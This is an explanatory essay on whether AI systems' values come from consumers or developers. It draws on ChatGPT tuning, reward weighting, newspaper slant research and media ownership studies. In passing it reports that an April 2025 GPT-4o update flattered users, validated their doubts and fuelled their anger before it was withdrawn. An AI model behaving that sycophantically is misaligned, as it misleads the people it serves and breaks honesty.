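# Whether AI reflects the values of its consumers or of its developers

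## What it means for an AI system to reflect someone's values

An AI system such as a chatbot takes a tone, declines some requests and puts some considerations ahead of others when it gives advice, and it could behave differently in each respect. Researchers and critics often call these tendencies the system's values, but they disagree about where the values come from. According to one account, companies build what they expect buyers and users to want, so consumers' tastes shape the system through sales, ratings and usage (the consumer channel). According to the other, the outlook of the people who build the system, such as engineers, designers, managers and owners, shapes it whether or not any customer asked for that (the developer channel). Both channels can affect the same product, which makes it difficult to tell how much each contributes.

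The warmth of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, shows how hard it can be to separate users' values from the developer's. In August 2025, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company made its new model GPT-5 warmer by default because users had found it too reserved and professional. The warmth consisted of small acknowledgements such as "Good question", which OpenAI distinguished from sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In December the company added a setting that lets each user adjust the warmth. Some users were already complaining about the tone of a newer model, GPT-5.2, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI made that model more conversational in January 2026 and more measured in February.

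Users' complaints led OpenAI to adjust how warm ChatGPT is, but OpenAI's staff chose which complaints to act on, what would count as warmth, where warmth turns into flattery, and which internal tests would detect the difference. Users can change the warmth setting for their own accounts, within a range that OpenAI chose.

### What counts as a value

Psychologists tie values to importance and preference. *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2024) cites two standard definitions. Rokeach defines a value as an enduring belief that one way of acting, or one end state, is preferable to its opposite. Schwartz defines values as goals that hold across situations and guide a person's life. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) stresses that a value ranks the available options and motivates the choice among them. For example,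 someone who values saving time makes a sandwich instead of a risotto.

The ranking is the part that applies to software. For an AI system, a value is a standing preference for one kind of behaviour over another, and it shows in what the system does, refuses and emphasises. Undeserved praise for one weak essay may be an accident, but the same praise across thousands of conversations amounts to a preference for pleasing over candour. The system doesn't need beliefs or feelings to have values in this sense. Refusals are the easiest evidence to collect. Emphasis is harder to detect, since two answers about tax policy can contain the same facts and differ only in which fact comes first.

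Agreement on an abstract word such as "fairness" is almost no evidence that an AI system shares a group's values. Axios noted in *AI's next fight is over whose values it should hold* (2024) that a company can train its chatbot to respect human life and still have to decide how the chatbot handles conversations about abortion. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes a polluting factory that one person defends for the good of the community, because it brings jobs, and another opposes for the good of the same community. A claim that a system shares a group's values therefore needs to be checked against the system's answers to particular questions.

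### Who the developers and the consumers are

A developer is the company that makes an AI system. The industry also uses the word for outside customers who build products on a company's model. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which states how the company's models should behave, uses it in this second sense when it refers to empowering "users and developers" (OpenAI, 2025).

People within the company that makes a model want different things. Programmers write the training code, designers choose the model's tone and settings, managers approve launches, and an owner can set the overall direction. Axios described Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, as explicitly designed to be an "anti-woke" alternative. Companies also hire labellers to write sample answers and judge the model's attempts, and the labellers may not share the staff's views. *A Survey of Large Language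 Models* (2023) reports that several studies found a mismatch between what researchers intended and what labellers did. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, the researchers labelled a small amount of data themselves, measured how far each labeller agreed with them, and used the result to filter the labellers, so those who remained had already shown some agreement with the company.

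"Consumer" covers both the customers who pay for an AI system and the people who use it. These may be different people, as when a bank buys a chatbot for its account holders. Advertisers can be customers too. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its two cheapest plans, while stating that advertising does not influence the answers.

Users also disagree with one another. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, and OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default could suit them all. Even a small matter can divide them. In September 2026, some users complained that ChatGPT opened nearly every reply with their name. After OpenAI told a model to use names less often, there were complaints that it had stopped using them. Keverenge (2026) reports in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* that the company admitted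 in December that it had overcorrected.

The wider public includes people who never use the product but are affected by it, such as a job applicant whose letter an AI system sorts. Governments also influence the system from outside. Axios reported that AI companies face pressure to adapt their systems to local attitudes on women's and LGBTQ rights, and that some regimes may want less criticism of themselves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would decline to enter a market only in extreme cases, and he was open to adjusting answers for different users or countries. Such a government is neither developer nor consumer, but its leverage depends partly on how much the company wants customers in that country.

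### How a language model is made, and who has a hand in it

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A training program first has the model predict each next word in a very large body of text, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word more likely. The people who wrote that text influence the resulting model, mostly without knowing it, and so do the programmers who choose and filter the sources.

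After this stage, a model continues text well but makes a poor assistant. Post-training, the next stage, shapes how it answers and behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT, which begin with training the model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. The people who write these answers influence the model's behavior, as do the staff who tell them what "ideal" means. When an older model writes the answers, they pass on the earlier decisions that shaped that model.

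*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, gives an unusually frank account of whose preferences influenced the model. It lists the labellers and the researchers, who wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. It also lists OpenAI's customers, whose requests to earlier models supplied the training prompts, and in some cases the customers' own end-users. The paper adds that these customers do not represent everyone who uses or is affected by language models. Commercial training has changed a good deal since 2022, but the list is still a good guide to the parties involved.

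Next come reward signals: scores for the model's answers that make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The model receives a prompt and writes several responses, the training program scores them, and an update shifts the model towards the better-scoring ones. OpenAI combines many signals, covering among other things whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec. Their relative weights matter as much as the scores. Suppose, in a simplified case, that one signal measures helpfulness and another caution, each from 0 to 1. A frank answer to a medical question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for caution, and a guarded answer scores the reverse. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on caution, the totals are

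- frank answer: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78
- guarded answer: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62

and training favours frankness. Swap the weights and the guarded answer wins by the same margin, although nobody has changed a single score. This is why it matters who controls which number. Users can supply some of the scores, for instance through thumbs-up ratings, while the company sets the weights.

After training, the developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A system prompt can change the model's behaviour without retraining, and OpenAI used one to change ChatGPT's personality in January 2026. Customers who build on a model can write their own instructions, and ChatGPT's users can save theirs. Some of these instructions carry more authority than others. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a user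 who asks for a mocking "roast" should generally get one, despite a default against abuse, but that no user can override the rule against helping to make a bomb.

OpenAI then tests the candidate model with prepared questions and safety checks. Next, its experts talk to the model in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks", which it says involve judgement and taste. Finally, a small number of real users try the model, and the company compares their ratings, their preferences between paired answers and their patterns of use.

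A developer decides whether to release a model, and it may receive conflicting feedback from users and expert testers. Before OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, trial users liked the new version, but some of the expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' feedback, so consumers influenced the decision even though they didn't make it. The company began withdrawing the update within days because the model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and it later called the launch the wrong decision.

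### Three questions in one

"Whose values does this system reflect?" can be a question about resemblance, meaning whose preferences the system's behaviour matches. It can also be about cause, meaning whose wishes made the system behave this way, so that it would behave differently if they had wanted something else. Or it can be about what is right, meaning whose values the system ought to show.

A match between an AI system's answers and a group's opinions is weak evidence that the group caused those answers. If a chatbot's answers on immigration match its programmers' opinions, the programmers may have steered it that way, but it may also have absorbed those opinions from its training text, or paying customers may share them and have rewarded answers that agreed. Comparing the chatbot's answers with an opinion poll of the programmers cannot distinguish these explanations. An experiment that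 changes one input and holds the rest fixed can, at least in principle, so experiments are better evidence of cause than surveys.

Developers can also cause an AI system to behave in ways that don't reflect their own values. A team that dislikes chatty software may build a chatty assistant because chatty assistants sell. Consumers' taste then explains the chattiness, even though the developers produced it. So the fact that employees wrote an assistant's instructions doesn't prove that the instructions reflect developers' values. The test is whether the employees would have written different instructions if consumers had wanted something else.

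Deciding whose values an AI system should reflect takes a different kind of argument from finding out whose values it does reflect. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) argues that technology should fit a widely endorsed vision of flourishing as well as its designers' personal moral beliefs. Tzeng and Dignum treat reconciling conflicting values as a problem of norms and social choice that optimisation alone cannot solve. The InstructGPT researchers declined to claim that they, their labellers or their customers were the right source of preferences. These positions do not establish whose values a given chatbot shows today or how they got there. The dispute between the consumer channel and the developer channel is mostly about those two factual questions.

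### The objection that values are never in the machine

Johnson and Verdicchio think that talk of values getting "into" an AI system is confused. If "AI" means a computational artefact (code running on a machine), it can't contain values, because values are social ideas that people hold, interpret and revise. If "AI" means the whole arrangement of machines, people and institutions, it does include values, but only the people hold them. In Johnson and Verdicchio's view, people attribute values to a system because of its effects on things they care about.

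Their best case is an experiment by Lambrecht and Tucker on job advertisements. A gender-neutral advertisement for science and engineering jobs reached fewer women than men on a social network. The network auctioned each chance to show an advertisement, and young women cost more to reach because sellers of consumer products bid heavily for them. Keeping costs down therefore meant showing the job advertisement to fewer women, even though the code contained no preference against them.

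Another example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Trolls fed it abuse, it began publishing racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down in less than a day. On this analysis, the racism belonged to a system that included the trolls. A similar question arises with Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system. Suppose its designers embedded the value of defending Israeli lives in its code, and Hamas then found a tactic that got missiles through. It would be unclear whether the code still embodied that value, even though none of the code had changed.

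The Iron Dome argument seems the weakest of these. A system that tries and fails to intercept missiles still ranks interception above letting them through, just as a losing chess program still plays to win. If a value is a standing preference in behaviour, a bad outcome does not by itself remove it. Johnson and Verdicchio's main target, the philosopher van de Poel, may also be closer to their view than they acknowledge. According to the summary of his account in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, an AI system includes people and institutions as well as technical parts.

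Swoboda and Lauwaert answer the objection more directly. They note that hardly anyone means "in" literally. To call a technology laden with a value is to say that its design gives good reason to expect effects in line with that value. They cite tests by Pan and colleagues, who compared agents playing 134 text-based adventure games with and without an "artificial conscience". This was a language model that scored each possible action for immorality and made the worse ones less attractive. Agents with the conscience behaved better on ten kinds of wrongdoing and worse on three: deception, betrayal and trespassing. Only the agent changed, so the difference in conduct must come from the agent. Johnson and Verdicchio could fairly reply that people supplied every judgement of what counts as immoral, both in the conscience's training data and in the scoring of the games.

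That reply leaves the original question mostly intact. Johnson and Verdicchio allow that engineers may agree to treat a line of code as standing for a value, and object mainly when such talk misleads outsiders into thinking that better code will fix everything. Without the word "embedded", one can still ask which people, acting at which point, make a system behave one way rather than another. That question can be answered for their own examples. With Tay, users supplied the abuse, and Microsoft chose to let the program learn from them. With the job advertisement, advertisers bid up the price of reaching young women, and the platform built the auction to serve its paying customers.

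## The case that AI follows its consumers

People who think AI systems reflect their consumers argue that most commercial software, like the auction for job advertisements, serves whoever pays for it. If the staff build their own tastes into a product and buyers don't share them, sales fall. The company then either changes the product or loses the business to a rival, so the products that last are the ones buyers want.

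*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou et al., 2025) applies this argument to AI. Companies have replaced universities as the main builders of AI, and surveyed developers report pressure to put performance and innovation ahead of ethics. Governments, companies and non-profits have published many ethical frameworks, but there is little evidence that these changed how anyone builds AI systems. Carroll and colleagues argue that the frameworks failed because abstract moral theory gives a business little reason to act, whereas customers who trust a product use it more. They recommend that designers start from users' preferences. This recommendation assumes that companies respond to customers far more readily than to principles.

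If the premise is right, the employees who write a chatbot's instructions are mostly passing on what the market told them.

### A small model

An example with invented numbers shows when this argument should hold. Suppose that positions on some disputed matter, such as a political question or how bluntly a chatbot should give bad news, run along a line from 0 to 1. Each user holds a position v, and the system takes a position m. A user's willingness to pay falls by t(v − m)², where t measures how strongly users react to a mismatch. Doubling the mismatch therefore quadruples the drop.

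The developer has its own position, d. If it ships a product with a different position, m, it loses L(m − d)² per user, perhaps because staff resign or an owner is unhappy. L is how much weight the developer gives its own view, or is able to give it.

The developer chooses m to make the two losses together as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives t(m − average v) + L(m − d) = 0, and therefore

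m = (t × average v + L × d) / (t + L)

The system ends up at a weighted average of what users want and what the developer wants. If 70 users want 0.2 and 30 want 0.8, their average is 0.38. If the developer wants 0.9, and the weights are t = 3 for the users' average and L = 1 for the developer, the system ends up at m = (3 × 0.38 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.51, which neither the developer nor any user wanted.

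| Case | t | L | Users' position that counts | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Users hardly notice or care | 0.1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Rivalry makes indulgence ruinous | 3 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Only the users at 0.8 might leave | 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

When t is close to zero, the developer decides. This can be because users are indifferent, or because they would care but don't know what position the system takes. When L is close to zero, users decide. A developer with strong views may still behave as if L were zero, because a company competing for every sale can't spend money on its opinions. A large market has a similar effect if the developer's loss is a fixed amount, such as one owner's annoyance. Ten times as many users would cut that loss per user to a tenth, which moves m from 0.51 to 0.40.

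The table's last row needs more explanation. The formula assumes that every user's displeasure costs the developer money. But a company that charges everyone the same price loses money only from users who were close to leaving, since a devoted user who becomes slightly less devoted keeps paying. *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) traces this problem to prices, which don't reflect how much quality matters to buyers who would purchase anyway. If the 70 users at 0.2 would stay through almost any change and the 30 at 0.8 are wavering, the developer aims at 0.8, and m rises to about 0.83. The result still depends on consumers, but only on a minority of them, and most users get a system far from their taste. Because 0.83 is close to the developer's own 0.9, an auditor might well attribute the result to the developer.

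### Readers and owners of newspapers

Economists have studied a similar question about newspapers. *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) estimated roughly how much the political slant of American daily papers follows their readers' politics and how much it follows their owners'. Shapiro summarised an early version by saying that papers were "targeting their political slant to their customers' demand" (quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *Is “media bias” just good business?*, 2006).

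Gentzkow and Shapiro measured slant in hundreds of newspapers by comparing their wording with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress. In 2005, congressional Republicans called the tax on inherited wealth the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. The *Washington Post*, which many people regard as liberal, used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax". In the conservative *Washington Times*, the ratio was only 1.3.

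Gentzkow and Shapiro extended the method from this pair of phrases to 1,000 phrases of two or three words that separated the parties well and appeared regularly in newspapers. For each phrase, they estimated how its use in Congress varied with George W. Bush's 2004 vote share in the speaker's constituency. They then counted the phrases in 433 newspapers, leaving out opinion pieces and Associated Press stories where they could. From these counts they estimated Bush's vote share in the constituency that a politician with each newspaper's vocabulary would represent, and this estimate is the newspaper's slant. It allows comparisons between newspapers but does not show which of them is unbiased.

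The measure of slant is noisy. It had a correlation of 0.61 with the true figure among members of Congress, whose politics the economists could check. Squaring the correlation gives 0.37, so about 63 percent of the variation in measured slant was probably error.

Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated demand from the circulation of 290 papers by zip code, using a squared penalty for mismatch much like the one in the illustration. Within a single metropolitan area, papers with more Republican language sold relatively better in zip codes where more political donations went to Republicans, and papers with more Democratic language showed the opposite pattern. A paper that moved one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant would lose about 18 percent of its variable profit. The standard error is 10 percentage points, so the true loss could be very small or twice as large. The working-paper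 version (Gentzkow and Shapiro 2006) used a simpler demand model and put the loss of circulation at about 3 percent. Readers seem to care about slant, but how much they care is much less certain than the published figure suggests.

Newspapers behaved as the market argument predicts. The average paper's slant was 0.473, close to the estimated profit-maximising value of 0.460. Across 429 papers, differences in local voting explained nearly 20 percent of the variation in slant, and 22 percent when the economists compared papers within the same state. Ownership explained about 4 percent, which they could not distinguish from zero, though they could reject the hypothesis that readers and owners mattered equally. Papers with the same owner did resemble one another, with a correlation of 0.29, but owners tend to buy papers in the same region. Once the economists allowed for state and local voting,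 the correlation fell to 0.09. Political donations by owners and executives did not predict slant either. *What Drives the Political Slant of Daily Newspapers?* (2007), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes these results to profit, because owners make more money by reflecting their readers' views than by imposing their own.

Most of the variation is probably measurement error, which no theory could explain, so 20 percent is a stronger result for the consumer theory than it may sound. If 37 percent of the variation is real, readers account for roughly 60 percent of that part and owners for about 10 percent. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the measure is as noisy for newspapers as for politicians.

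A newspaper's politics could also match its readers' because the paper persuades them. To check, Gentzkow and Shapiro predicted each area's politics from its church attendance between 1972 and 1998, which the local paper is unlikely to have changed. They found an effect of about the same size.

They also considered the staff, a newspaper's closest equivalent to an AI company's programmers. Reporters and editors cost a typical paper about 10 percent of its variable profit. If matching readers' politics is worth 18 percent of that profit, hiring reporters willing to write what readers want would be worthwhile unless they cost over 180 percent more than local ones. This argument depends heavily on the 18 percent figure, which is uncertain. If the true figure were 3 percent, a premium of 30 percent would cancel the benefit. Leading AI researchers are also probably harder to replace than local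 reporters.

Gentzkow and Shapiro warn that a broad average can hide an owner's influence on particular subjects. They cite a study by Gilens and Hertzman, which found that newspapers covered the 1996 Telecommunications Act more favourably when their parent companies stood to gain from it. An AI company would have a similar interest in how its chatbot describes AI regulation, for example, and few users would be watching for bias on that subject.

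### What happened when Sinclair bought television stations

A change of owner is a more direct test than a comparison of newspapers at one moment, because the audience stays the same. In September 2017 the Sinclair Broadcast Group, a television company with a conservative reputation, bought a group of local stations. Martin and McCrain compared the stations' news transcripts before and after the purchase with those of other stations in the same markets. According to a later summary in *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues, 2024), the stations shifted their coverage from local to national politics and framed the news more conservatively.

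The changes were large. National politics gained about three percentage points of news time, an increase of roughly a quarter. The stations' language, measured with a version of Gentzkow and Shapiro's method, moved right by about one standard deviation among local stations. A news programme with a typical audience of 25,000 households lost an estimated 600, a change too small to tell apart from zero, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 700. It is therefore hard to argue that Sinclair was giving local viewers coverage they had wanted but lacked.

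In the model's terms, d changed, m followed it, and willingness to watch barely changed, so t seems to be small for political coverage on local television.

Sinclair's political outlook may not explain the whole change. The stations also gave more time to scandals surrounding President Trump, which a purely partisan owner would have played down. Making one national segment and showing it everywhere costs less than local reporting in dozens of cities, so cost, rather than the values of viewers or the owner, probably explains some of the shift.

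Martin and colleagues extended the comparison to 216 purchases by the three largest owners of American stations. Sinclair reduced coverage of local events and local politics by around 10 percent, Nexstar increased it by a similar amount, and Gray had no significant effect. Viewership of the stations Sinclair bought did not measurably change, and the researchers could rule out a fall of 2.2 to 2.7 percent or more. They conclude that viewers this unresponsive only weakly constrain owners.

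These results show that an owner can have considerable freedom to depart from an audience's preferences even when the product has long matched them. Viewers who come for weather and sport may put up with political coverage they wouldn't have chosen. The results don't refute Gentzkow and Shapiro, who studied newspapers and compared many places at a single time.

### How far newspapers resemble AI models

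People use chatbots for code, homework and recipes as well as politics, and a user who gets good code may tolerate an irritating answer about taxation. In this respect a chatbot is more like a local television station than a newspaper, so the Sinclair result may be the better guide.

Gentzkow and Shapiro's analysis of owners and readers also leaves out the newspapers that most resemble an AI company. It excludes the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal*, *USA Today* and the *Christian Science Monitor* because none has a well-defined local market. The remaining papers each serve one area and can adjust to its politics. A leading AI model serves many countries at once, so its developer can't match the politics of a single local majority. There are also too few leading developers to repeat the statistical comparison that Gentzkow and Shapiro made across 429 newspapers.

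However, a newspaper prints much the same political news for everyone, while a model can answer each user differently. If the developer in the illustration could choose a separate m for each group, it would give the 70 users 0.375 and the 30 users 0.825. The average is still 0.51, but each group now gets something closer to its own view. Consumers could therefore influence AI more than they influenced print. Users can also choose among rival systems, and researchers have run experiments to test whether partisans prefer a chatbot that shares their politics.

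Newspaper readers have an advantage over chatbot users because they can all look at the same front page and argue about it. Chatbot users get their answers in private, and two who suspect a slant may have asked different questions.

### Objections to the market argument

Only a few companies make the leading models, and critics doubt that so few companies face much competitive pressure. Defenders can point out that nearly all the local markets in the newspaper study were monopolies, and the papers still followed their readers, since even a monopolist loses sales when people stop buying. But Spence's argument applies fully to a monopolist, which has reason to please people who might give up the product but little reason to please those who can't do without it.

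Switching to another chatbot or model may also be difficult. Users may lose saved instructions and past conversations, and businesses may have to rebuild their software. Companies still compete for newcomers, who have nothing to leave behind, but newcomers may want different things from established users. Sinclair's television viewers mostly stayed even though changing the channel takes almost no effort, which suggests that the difficulty of switching is only part of why people stay.

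A more serious problem arises when the customer who pays is not the person who uses the system. A bank that buys a chatbot wants it to be cheap and to keep the bank out of trouble, and its account holders may want something else. Defenders answer that account holders can change banks, so their wishes reach the developer through the bank. This works tolerably well when the bank has many competitors, but badly for a job applicant whose letter an AI system sorts. The applicant doesn't choose the system and usually can't take the application elsewhere, so consumer pressure on the developer reflects the employer's values.

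Buyers also can't respond to values they can't see, such as a model's habit of leaving out certain considerations. In the model this makes t small even for users who hold strong views. Defenders reply that outsiders can check on users' behalf, and that users notice more than critics assume. Complaints about flattery helped lead OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o within days, and Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that ordinary Americans perceive political slant in chatbots' answers when someone shows them examples. But users could see the flattery in everyday conversation, whereas a loan applicant could not detect a bias in how a model ranks applicants from their own dealings with it.

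The hardest objection to answer concerns people who want one thing as buyers and another as citizens. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports surveys of Americans about self-driving cars that face an unavoidable accident. A "utilitarian" car minimises total deaths, even if that means sacrificing its own passengers. In one survey, 76 percent of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants who imagined riding with a family member rated how likely they were to buy a car on a scale from 0 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them. Participants also disliked the idea of a law that imposed utilitarian cars on everyone. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without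 such a law and 21 with it.

A manufacturer that followed these buyers would sell protective cars to people who believe that utilitarian cars are better. Consumers hold both preferences, but only the one for protective cars reaches the manufacturer through sales. The gap may be narrower in practice than these figures suggest. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that participants who imagined riding alone still slightly preferred the utilitarian car, and that the average car carries fewer than 1.5 people. The answers were also all hypothetical, from people who had probably never ridden in a self-driving car. Still, the same split could easily appear with chatbots. Someone may think that chatbots in general should correct people who are wrong, but cancel their subscription to one that corrects them too often.

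### Which principles users choose

Carroll and colleagues studied which values users would reward. They took eleven principles, including privacy, fairness, transparency and sustainability, from an earlier review of 84 ethical frameworks. Their 829 participants lived in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each participant imagined one situation (medical treatment, a bank loan or a course of study) and made eleven choices, each between two AI systems. Each system had four of the principles, described in plain language, so participants had to trade one principle against another.

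Privacy came first, followed by justice and fairness, and then transparency. Sustainability and solidarity came last. The ranking is clear, but the preferences are mild. Privacy scored 0.226 in the statistical model and solidarity scored zero, which means that people would choose a system offering privacy over an otherwise identical one offering solidarity about 56 percent of the time.

That average conceals large differences between people. The best-fitting analysis divided participants into four groups:

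- The "ethically disengaged", 47 percent, showed almost no preference among the principles except a slight one for responsibility.
- "Balanced moderates", 32 percent, gave some weight to nearly everything.
- The "privacy-centric", 13 percent, cared far more about privacy than about anything else.
- The "safety conscious", 8 percent, put avoiding harm well ahead of the rest.

By the same calculation, a safety-conscious participant would choose a system with a promise to avoid harm over one with a promise of solidarity about 89 percent of the time. Carroll and colleagues suggest that disengaged participants trust institutions to look after ethics for them. That may be true, but people who clicked through the questions without much thought would produce the same flat pattern.

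Preferences also varied by country and use. Australians gave privacy a weight of 0.372, while Chinese participants gave it 0.076. Participants cared more about avoiding harm in medical treatment and put fairness first for bank loans. A developer that followed its users would therefore build different systems for different countries and uses, as Carroll and colleagues recommend.

These findings give the market argument mixed support. About a fifth of participants held strong preferences on a single principle, and if such people are also the quickest to leave, a company has reason to give their views disproportionate weight. But nearly half would have put little pressure on a developer over any of the principles. The experiment also removed the obstacles that weaken demand in real life. Participants saw each system's principles on a label, paid nothing extra for the ones they liked, and could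 always choose between systems, whereas a borrower rarely gets to pick the system that assesses the loan.

### Changing a system's values through demand

If consumers determine an AI system's values, then replacing a company's staff or owner will not change those values for long, because the next team will face the same customers. Gentzkow and Shapiro similarly conclude that diverse ownership of the press may not be essential for diverse political content. On this view, someone who dislikes how a chatbot behaves should try to change what its customers know or how they act together.

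To inform consumers, independent testers can publish how different models answer the same questions, and regulators can require companies to disclose how their models rank job or loan applicants. Making it easy to move saved conversations to a rival would also help, because companies would have more reason to keep users who could easily leave. These measures will have little effect on people who know what a system does and don't mind.

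Organising demand is useful where a single user has no influence. A school system or government department that buys for thousands of people can write requirements into its contract, and a developer may meet them even if it would ignore the same request from one parent. These buyers can also ask for qualities that people favour as citizens but neglect as shoppers, such as fairness to job applicants who will never be the developer's customers. Self-driving cars show the limits of this approach. A city could buy a fleet of utilitarian taxis, but private buyers could still choose cars that put their passengers first, and Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that a law against those cars would put many people off buying a self-driving car.

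## The case that AI follows its developers

A city that buys utilitarian self-driving taxis can require in the contract that they minimise deaths. The contract leaves open how many serious injuries are as bad as one death, and how likely it must be that a shape is a pedestrian before a car swerves. The officials who sign it probably won't have thought about either question. The manufacturer's engineers have to settle both, often by entering a number, before the taxis can run.

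People who think AI systems reflect their developers argue that no requirement, whether it comes from a customer, a survey or a law, settles every detail of a system, so someone has to use their judgement to fill in the rest (the underspecification argument). The people who do this belong to a small group that doesn't resemble the public. When nobody tells them what to do, they use their own sense of what is reasonable, and the system comes to reflect it, even if they aren't pursuing an agenda.

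Many of these choices are tiny, but they can add up if people with a similar outlook make them. Suppose a team makes 100 choices that customers never notice, and each moves a chatbot's answers by 0.01 on a political scale from 0 to 1. An auditor who examined any one of these choices would find almost nothing wrong with it. If each choice is equally likely to go either way, most of the effects cancel, and the typical net shift is 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. If the team shares an outlook and 70 of the choices go the same way, the net shift is (70 − 30) × 0.01 = 0.4.

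### From bridges to software

The political theorist Langdon Winner made an influential version of the argument in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986; first published in 1980). He argued that people should judge machines by the forms of power they embody as well as by their efficiency. In his most famous example, Robert Moses, who built New York's parkways, made the overpasses too low for buses to keep out poor and black New Yorkers, who were less likely to own cars. Historians dispute the story, partly because New York banned buses from the parkways anyway. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest treating it as a thought experiment, since a designer could build prejudice into an overpass even if Moses didn't.

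Winner's account of a Chicago factory fits the developer channel better. In the 1880s the owner, Cyrus McCormick II, installed casting machines that made worse parts at a higher cost. By the time he abandoned them three years later, he had used them to break the moulders' union. No customer wanted worse parts at a higher price, so the owner's aims explain the machines better than demand does. Winner also thought that technology could have such effects without anyone intending them. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester to save labour, but it was so expensive that the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 to about 600 in roughly a decade.

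Friedman and Nissenbaum, in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), extended this kind of analysis to software. They called a system biased if it discriminates systematically and unfairly against some people, and they sorted biases by origin:

- Pre-existing bias comes from people or institutions and is there before anyone writes the program. A bank manager's prejudice, for instance, can enter the requirements for loan software.
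- Technical bias comes from the limits of the machine or from the way programmers formalise a problem. If a list of possible transplant recipients runs over several screens, the patients on the opening screen have an advantage.
- Emergent bias appears after release, when the users differ from the ones the designers expected. A cash machine with written instructions works badly in a neighbourhood where few people can read.

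This typology complicates the case that AI follows its developers. Pre-existing bias can come from a developer's own outlook, but also from the client's or society's. The transplant list and the cash machine fail because their designers overlooked something, not because they intended the failure. Still, what people overlook depends on who they are. A designer raised by parents who couldn't read would probably have spotted the problem with the cash machine.

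The researcher Kate Crawford applied the argument to AI in a *New York Times* article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (2016). She wrote that, like earlier technologies, "artificial intelligence will reflect the values of its creators", and concluded that it matters who designs the systems and who sits on company boards. But much of her evidence, such as photo software that labelled black people as gorillas, concerned training data, which she linked to the creators because engineers often choose the images. The Wall Street Journal's *If Machines Take Over, Who Will Be in Charge?* reported her complaint that the people who design these systems are in some ways "the least well-trained to think about the problems". It also quoted the futurist Amy Webb, who counted nine companies largely deciding the direction of AI.

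*The Challenge of Value Alignment* argues that people can encode a richer set of values in AI than in simpler artefacts. AI developers therefore have more ways to build in their own judgement than the designer of a bridge, who has only a few.

### Where developers' judgement enters

Developers first choose what to build and how to measure success. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a product team that tunes a disease detector to miss as few cases as possible, at the cost of more false alarms. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 patients are ill. A sensitive setting catches 95 of them and raises 900 false alarms, while a cautious setting catches 80 and raises 200. A clinic that asked for "the most accurate system" would get the cautious one, because it makes 220 mistakes rather than 905. But the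 sensitive setting catches 15 more cases for 700 more false alarms, so it is better if a missed illness is more than about 47 times as bad as a false alarm. Few clinics have ever said how much worse a missed illness is, so the team makes that judgment when it chooses a setting.

Developers also select the training data. The New Republic's *Turns Out Algorithms Are Racist* describes a research group's advice to add images that developers tend to leave out, such as men doing the dishes or two women getting married. A company that orders image-recognition software is unlikely to check for either, so the software reflects the developer's idea of a complete collection.

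Developers of language models write down how the models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company expects to keep doing this as models become more capable. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, but people disagree about what "helpful and safe" means, and greater intelligence wouldn't settle which trade-off to make. In one of the company's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan without first asking the user to justify the business, though a doctor who treats lung cancer might have written a different example.

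A developer can change which values come first without changing who rates the answers. OpenAI's researchers told labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when judging answers for InstructGPT's training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. At the next stage, developers can also change the priorities by adjusting the weights on reward signals, and users never see those weights.

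After training, a developer can change a model's behaviour within hours by rewriting its system prompt, as xAI has done with Grok. OpenAI has the same power over ChatGPT, but has promised never to use system messages to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity.

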